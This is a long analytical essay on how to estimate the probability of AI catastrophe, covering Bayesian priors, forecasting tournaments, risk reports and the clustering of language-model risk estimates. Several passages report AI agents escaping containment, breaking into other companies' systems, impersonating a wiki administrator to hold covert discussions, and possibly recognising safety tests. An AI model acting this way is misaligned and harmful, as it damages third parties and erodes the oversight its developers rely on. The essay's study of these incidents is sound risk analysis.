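As with the 80 years of nuclear weapons, a short record is weak evidence even when the theories do give it different probabilities. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a blog post, gives the example of sending new weapons to Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia will respond with a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other there is no such chance. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries without a nuclear response should still assign the first theory a probability of 48.5%. It would take 114 such deliveries to bring that down to about 9%.

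### The argument that the number depends on the framework

An essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026 turns this worry into a general argument against precise figures. It calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and bring the frameworks' estimates close together. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, so a figure for it mostly reflects the framework of the person who gives it. The argument assumes a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power, so the problem doesn't come from human bias.

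A Bayesian reasoner needs a prior, and one well-known rule favours theories with short descriptions. Each extra binary digit halves a theory's prior probability. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in. The essay contrasts Yudkowsky's outlook, in which AI escaping control is the simplest thing to expect, with that of Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

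Suppose one reasoner uses a language that describes dangerous futures in ten fewer binary digits than safe ones, and another uses a language that does the reverse. The first starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of a dangerous future and the second with 1,024 to 1 against. If a dangerous future carries a 90% risk of catastrophe and a safe one 1%, their overall estimates are about 90% and 1.1%. Evidence that doubles the odds of a dangerous future would raise the second estimate only to 1.2%. The essay doesn't conclude that every prior is acceptable, because the length of the translation between the two languages limits how far apart their priors can be.

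More evidence might not bring them together, because the same observation can move them in opposite directions. The essay's example is a new AI model that finds a large number of unknown software flaws. One camp might see a dangerous ability, and the other a tool for fixing the flaws before criminals find them. The two reasoners start twenty doublings apart in their odds. If each observation moves them one doubling closer or one further apart, the time they need to agree depends on how often the second happens:

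| Share of observations that push them apart | Average number needed for agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 49% | 1,000 |
| 50% or more | no finite average |

The essay separately argues that any practical test for existential catastrophe will misclassify some futures. Such a catastrophe is a *permanent* loss, and nobody can confirm permanence by watching for a limited time, because humanity might recover later. People who use different tests will therefore estimate the probability of different things. This problem doesn't affect estimates of extinction by a given date, because whether anyone is alive on 1 January 2101 has a definite answer. Even for permanent loss, the proof shows only that a test must misclassify some futures, which may be very improbable.

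Most of the mathematics follows from one premise, that the evidence we can gather is about equally probable whether AI is dangerous or safe. If that is true, Bayes's rule leaves everyone close to their prior, and we don't need a theorem about description lengths to show it. The premise is a claim about AI and the evidence, so mathematics can't establish it.

### Whether ordinary knowledge can separate the theories

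A commenter challenged the premise by imagining aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose telescopes show a Moon-sized object heading straight for them. The aliens could still predict the result from physics. The commenter argued that people can likewise learn a great deal about AI from what they know of algorithms, economics and politics, and that this would be more than enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the question.

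The essay's author agreed about the aliens. The event the aliens face is unprecedented, but they understand the mechanism because they have seen gravity and collisions at work elsewhere. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. The author added that a large amount of data doesn't help unless the theories make different predictions about it. Two theories might agree on everything observed so far and differ only in what they predict about catastrophe.

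Evidence available before the event cannot favour either of two theories that fit it equally well, but it can change the probability of danger as a whole by counting against other theories. Suppose 80% of the probability we give to dangerous futures goes to versions with visible trouble early on, and 20% to versions with none until it is too late. Suppose also that safe futures have a 10% chance of similar trouble. If no trouble appears, the Bayes factor for danger is 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22, and someone who began at even odds should fall to an 18% probability of danger. The remaining dangerous theories fit the record perfectly, but danger as a whole is much less probable because the versions that predicted early trouble have failed. If trouble does appear, the factor is 8 and the same person should rise to 89%.

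Pessimists can't dismiss contrary evidence by saying that the catastrophe would come without warning, unless they had already given that version of their hypothesis most of the probability. Sceptics also can't dismiss every incident as an early problem that will be fixed, unless they expected such incidents all along.

### Present belief and expected future belief

A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might reasonably hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one:

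estimate now = sum of (probability of each later estimate × that estimate)

If someone sees a 10% chance that they will later have good reason to put the risk at 5% or more, they must put it at 0.5% or more now, because 10% of 5% is 0.5% and the other possibilities can't lower the total. More generally, the chance that an estimate will ever rise by a factor of k can't exceed 1/k.

In a 2023 essay on AI risk, Carlsmith uses this rule to catch people, himself included, who wait for evidence that they already expect. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate now should be:

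0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

People in this position may say 10% because the danger still feels remote. Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake with his original 5%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if advanced, goal-directed AI arrived by 2070. He realised he would be far more worried than that if such machines were in front of him.

The rule allows changes in a direction we can foresee. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign only if there is no waterfall, so the passengers have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%. Similarly, a sceptic who expects powerful AI to arrive and probably turn out harmless should expect to become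 somewhat more worried before becoming less so. But a jump from 8% to 50% would need further explanation.

The limits are severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith applies them to Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million. Someone who holds that estimate can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. If seeing an impressive new model would raise their estimate to 1%, they must have given such a model less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing. The same limits apply to near-certain pessimists. Someone at 95% can allow no more than a 10% chance of ever coming down to 50%, and someone at 99.99% no more than a 1% chance of coming down to 99%.

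These limits apply only to estimates a person would have good reason to hold. A nervous flyer who knows they will panic on the plane shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash beforehand. Someone who breaks the rule shouldn't keep the old figure just to be consistent. Carlsmith, who soon raised his own 5% estimate, thinks the right response may simply be to say "oops" and admit the mistake.

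Anyone persuaded by the LessWrong essay can also use the rule to test their view. If no evidence can distinguish between the theories before the event, they should expect their own estimate to barely change however AI develops, but few people on either side seem to expect that.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 should change

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In June 2026, METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, reported that AI agents could complete benchmark tasks that would take people weeks. The tasks involved recreating complex programs without seeing the original code (METR, 2026).

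How much this should move a sceptic depends on where the low estimate came from. A sceptic who thought powerful AI had a 10% chance of arriving this century, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, would have put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. Raising the chance of arrival to 80% raises that risk to 0.8%, even if the sceptic's view of whether people can control AI stays the same. Sceptics and pessimists who always expected rapid progress have no reason to change their estimates, but a pessimist who was counting on a long delay should become more worried.

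Evidence about control is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

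An agent that attacks a real system while believing the system is part of an exercise is doing roughly what the exercise requires, so these incidents are weak evidence about whether advanced AI will have dangerous goals. They are better evidence about how well companies contain and monitor their systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that also had internet access, and the company didn't find a January incident until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is mildly reassuring, though Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage of the scan.

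OpenAI's incidents are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents escaped containment inside OpenAI in May and broke into other companies in July, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. They created an account that imitated the administrator's name with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter, according to a post quoted in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026).

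Yudkowsky and colleagues present all this as a step towards the disaster they predicted. Moody finds parts of it worrying but calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. He may be right about the word, but the Bayes factor depends on how likely the behaviour was under each theory, whatever we call it.

Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if advanced AI will be hard to control, and a 30% chance if it won't. Their occurrence then multiplies the odds that AI will be hard to control by 3, which raises a sceptic's probability from 1% to 2.9% and a pessimist's from 95% to 98.3%. A second incident with the same cause, such as training that rewards agents for finishing tasks by any available means, multiplies the odds by much less than 3.

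The incidents also count against one part of the pessimists' case, that AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, leaving people with no useful warning. People got several warnings, and some acted on them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want AI development as a whole to slow down. But Moody notes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before disclosing it, which suggests that the next warning may also be disclosed late.

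Both effects can operate at once. Suppose that, after seeing people respond, the pessimist lowers their estimate of the chance of disaster if AI is hard to control from 99% to 90%. Their overall estimate falls from 94% to 88%. If the sceptic lowers the same conditional estimate from 50% to 45%, their overall estimate still rises, from 0.5% to 1.3%. The same news has moved them in opposite directions, a possibility described in the LessWrong essay, but brought their estimates closer together.

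### What a judgement of low risk is worth

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report.

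Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

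That offers a sceptic little reassurance, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe leaves everyone alive whether its goals are good or bad. The LessWrong essay's premise therefore holds here, and survival has a Bayes factor of about 1. The review also gives a pessimist no new reason for alarm, because hardly anyone thought the models of mid-2026 could end humanity.

Good behaviour short of catastrophe is more informative, but mostly about the models that show it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) cited several weeks of use without a major incident as a reason for more confidence in one Claude model. That is reasonable, since the model could have caused smaller incidents. The dispute is about whether this evidence should also reassure us about stronger models. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved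 problem* (2025) that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones.

The main support for the low rating is also weakening. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

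A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by probability, and this rule is a reason to raise some low estimates now. Suppose a person's only reason for a low estimate is that today's AI is too weak, and they think there is a 90% chance that it will no longer be too weak in ten years. If they would then put the risk at 5%, their estimate for the longer period should now be at least 4.5%.

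Years without a catastrophe would also be better evidence of safety if models were more capable. If dangerous models had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and safe ones had none, five years without one would multiply the odds that the models are dangerous by 0.8⁵, or about a third.

### Signs that both sides could accept in advance

The LessWrong essay ends with a proposal that fits this evidence well: rival camps should look for an observable event that both expect to come before a catastrophe, and agree in advance which way it should move their estimates. Its examples include an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power without human help and, for pandemics, sustained transmission of a new disease between people.

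It is essential to agree on which direction a piece of evidence would move the estimate. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That position is inconsistent, because if seeing an event would raise an estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate, at least slightly.

Take a made-up example. The two sides agree to watch for an AI agent that copies itself to outside computers and runs there for a week without its developer's knowledge. They accept that this has a 60% chance of happening within three years if advanced AI will be hard to control, and a 5% chance if it won't. The event would then have a Bayes factor of 12 and its absence a factor of 0.42:

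| Probability that AI will be hard to control | If the event happens | If it doesn't | If three independent signs like it all fail to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 1% | 11% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Pessimist: 95% | 99.6% | 89% | 59% |

Good results in safety tests would be a poor sign of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a pessimist will say that a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Cotra adds that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

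A sign is also of limited use if only one company can see it. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge it.

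Sceptics and pessimists may find timing the hardest part to agree on. An AI that could steal $100 million of computing power might already be difficult to stop, so the two sides would also need to count smaller thefts and shorter escapes as evidence, which weaker systems could attempt while people could still respond.

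## What forecasting tournaments show about extreme estimates

Philip Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute have spent several years getting sceptics and pessimists to argue with each other and to look for signs that would change their minds. They have run a large tournament, a smaller follow-up and a regular panel of AI experts. Enough time has passed to check some of the early forecasts against events.

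### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. There were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

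*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Later, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. Nobody could soon score forecasts for dates after 2030, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. This method, called reciprocal scoring, is based on the assumption that the best way to guess other people's careful answers is to work out the truth yourself. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

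These are the median forecasts for AI. In the tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
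| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030, but only by a factor of 8 for extinction by 2100. The two groups also disagreed less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen. The experts put the probability of extinction at a quarter of the probability of catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at a little under a fifth.

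Opinions within each group varied a lot too. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' first answers ran from 0 to 21.9%, according to comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. An answer of exactly 0 is a mistake unless it was rounded, because no Bayes factor can raise a probability of 0.

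The superforecasters did not treat the risk from AI as negligible, although sceptics often quote their 0.38% estimate. When Hadshar and her colleagues asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various dangers, they gave AI the largest share.

It is also unclear how well anyone can estimate such small probabilities. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, said that most research on forecasting methods covers events with a probability between 20% and 80%. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters much less. A commenter replied that even half the effect, three orders of magnitude, would greatly change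 their estimates.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other. But the institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

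Overestimating other people's worry suggests a bias. Making ordinary short-range forecasts but alarming long-range ones is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who expects disaster only from much more powerful AI would also forecast this way.

The format may explain some of the failure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and he noticed nobody on his teams with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, as it had been before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and who began to see the problem as solvable after McCluskey pointed them to research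 on it.

Other participants complained about slow written discussions with a dozen mostly anonymous people. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) had recommended the worried experts. The participants read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

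Worried experts and sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Argument didn't account for all of this small change. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

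Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor do different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. They disagreed about four other things:

- how long AI would take to become *far* more capable than people in every relevant area
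- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

Each side in effect placed the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, doubted arguments with many steps, and wanted to see AI systems demonstrate dangerous abilities. The worried experts started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, so they thought humanity's prospects would be grim once AI was much more capable than people. This is largely the old disagreement about reference classes, and eight weeks of discussion didn't settle it.

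The researchers also asked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

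The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Since the present estimate has to equal the average of the later ones, we can work out what they should believe if there is no such finding:

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.091%

The result they expected would hardly change their view, but the result they thought very unlikely would multiply their estimate by ten. The worried experts would also become more worried if that unlikely result happened and less worried if it didn't. The question is therefore useful, even though answering it would close so little of the gap on average.

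The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The worried experts gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause a terrible outcome in that time, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very unhappy human lives. They differed mainly on timing. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

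A constant annual risk that added up to 30% over 1,000 years would reach about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. Part of the difference is that the thousand-year question counted more outcomes. The rest suggests that the sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100. Quoting their 0.12% as evidence that AI is basically safe therefore leaves out much of what they believed.

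### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers (the 172 presumably counts parts of the same question separately). In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the resulting Bayes factor in favour of the experts.

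| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Language models improved faster than expected at almost everything, and that one surprise largely explains all four results, so they aren't independent. If they were, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. The right factor is probably much closer to 3 or 4.

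The superforecasters did better on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The experts had expected it to cost $3.50, and the superforecasters $4.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

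The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy with their views about the long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither the superforecasters' good record nor their mistaken forecast about the mathematics olympiad therefore shows whether their 0.38% estimate is right.

More recent forecasts of AI have mostly made the same mistake. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what these leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

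Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined predictions of 2025 benchmark scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's speed may also have underestimated its danger if their low estimates of the risk depended on slow progress, as some superforecasters' estimates seem to have done. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The AGI scenario therefore contributed about 0.13 percentage points (13% of 1%) to the overall estimate.

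By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect AGI much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. That implies a chance of between 40% and 80% by 2070. If they still thought AGI carried a 1% risk of extinction, its contribution to extinction risk would now be 0.4–0.8%, or three to six times as much as before. The comparison is rough because the two surveys defined AGI differently, and the later one covered only mental work. Multiplying the medians from separate questions also may not give the median forecast for the combined outcome.

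### What the expert panel expected in 2026

In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about the risk of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress. Rapid progress meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Slow progress meant that it would be no more than a capable assistant. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

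| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and ignored everything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. These figures are for catastrophe, so the experts' estimates for extinction would have to be lower.

Even the 10% estimate for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed. This suggests that four years of surprisingly fast progress haven't raised typical expert estimates much, though the two groups contained different people, so it doesn't show that anyone became less worried. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill so many people.

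Superforecasters' median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Their low estimates of extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

### Why agreement among language models is weak evidence

Human estimates vary widely, but those of language models are much closer together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question that AI researchers had answered in the 2023 survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

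Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same answer separately. If each of n estimates has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the error of their average has this standard deviation:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Averaging 241 estimates would make the error about 15 times smaller if their errors were uncorrelated, but only 29% smaller if the correlation were 0.5. Averaging two independent estimates would reduce the error by about the same 29%. Adding another thousand models with the same correlation would make almost no difference.

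Language models learn from much of the same text, including the published surveys. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train the models in similar ways to give acceptable answers. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

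More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that is harder to explain as simple copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Newer models did not give higher estimates. They did agree more closely, but that could be just because they share more training data. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

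### Who chooses to take part

Human forecasters can also share a bias, especially if their views affect whether they take part. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Preventing human extinction is a major concern in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried about extinction than other people in their fields.

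About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A dropout rate as high as the experts' could shift the median estimate a lot without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 100 experts start a tournament, 60 putting the risk at 0.5% and 40 putting it at 10%, so the median is 0.5%. If 40 of the less worried experts and 11 of the more worried ones leave, 20 and 29 remain, and the median rises to 10%. This example is invented, and nobody has shown that the less worried experts were more likely to leave.

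Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI risk estimates are probably too high, emphasise this kind of selection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Many AI researchers entered the field because they believed AI could change the world, and people who believe that are more likely to think it could end the world. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who worry about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might estimate too low because they think people who want restrictive policies have the burden of justifying their numbers.

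That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but anyone who wants an accurate probability needs to consider both kinds of bias. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that mostly resolved within two years, when assuming no change is often a good strategy. Such tournaments tend to reward people who expect the world to carry on as usual. That habit is sensible for most purposes, but it would be a serious weakness in forecasting an unprecedented event.

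Skilled forecasters also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe from AI. A takeover might not kill 10% of people, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference in definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Samotsvety's figure came from 13 people, who may have been more interested in AI risk to begin with.

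### What a track record can't reveal

If we can't trust a group's make-up, we might hope to find the best individual forecasters by scoring them over many questions. Two scoring methods are common:

- The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

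Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither would expose someone who always exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, each predicting a different set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. Call this floor ε, so that ε = 0.01. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Only a fraction ε of the events, or 1 in 100, have a true probability below the floor. F and G behave in the same way on all the others.
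2. On those rare events, the floor costs G an average of roughly ε per event under the log score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over *all* events, the cost is therefore about ε² under the log score, or 1 in 10,000, and ε³ under the Brier score, or 1 in a million.
4. Luck also affects the scores, with a variance of about 0.1 per event. Over N events, luck moves the average by about √(0.1/N), and this has to be well below the cost of the floor before anyone can see that F is better.

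The number of forecasts, N, must therefore be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score, more than any person could make.

The calculation is right for ordinary tournaments, but the numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, luck would affect both in nearly the same way, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either score. If all the events also had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

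For extremely rare events, the rule of three gives an even smaller number. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance that none do. So a tournament of very unlikely events could expose a forecaster who never goes below 1%. Exposing a floor of one in a million would still take about 3 million events, and skill at predicting rare accidents, for example, might not carry over to AI.

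Narayanan and Kapoor say that the scoring penalty is much larger for estimates that are too low than for estimates that are too high. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset. But the size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule, and it applies only if the event happens while someone is keeping score. The next table compares two forecasters who are both wrong by a factor of 1,000. Each penalty is the average loss per question compared with a forecaster who gave the true probability.

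| | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Forecast | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average penalty, log score | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Average penalty, Brier score | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that none of 100 such events happens | 99.99% | 90% |

On average, the log score penalises a forecaster who goes too low about six times as much as one who goes too high. But nearly all of that penalty comes from rare events, so after 100 questions there is a 90% chance that none has occurred and the low forecaster scores slightly better than someone who gave the true probability. The Brier score, which is commonly used, penalises both errors equally and very little, so it can hide estimates that are too low just as easily as those that are too high.

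Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the harsh penalty leads uncertain forecasters to report the higher end of their range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the log score rewards reporting the *average* of the range. The average is also the right figure to use in a decision, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

None of these penalties works for extinction itself, because no one would be left to score the forecasters who had put its probability far too low. If humanity survives until 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the AI experts' 3%, but only by a Bayes factor of 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. Survival would count much more heavily against very high estimates, favouring the superforecasters' figure over one of 95% by a factor of about 20.

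## When a risk is too small to act on

Whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is non-negligible depends on what somebody proposes to do about it, what that would cost and how much of the risk it would remove. If an action costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk, and L is the loss if the disaster happens, the action is worth its cost when the probability of disaster is above:

p = C / (f × L)

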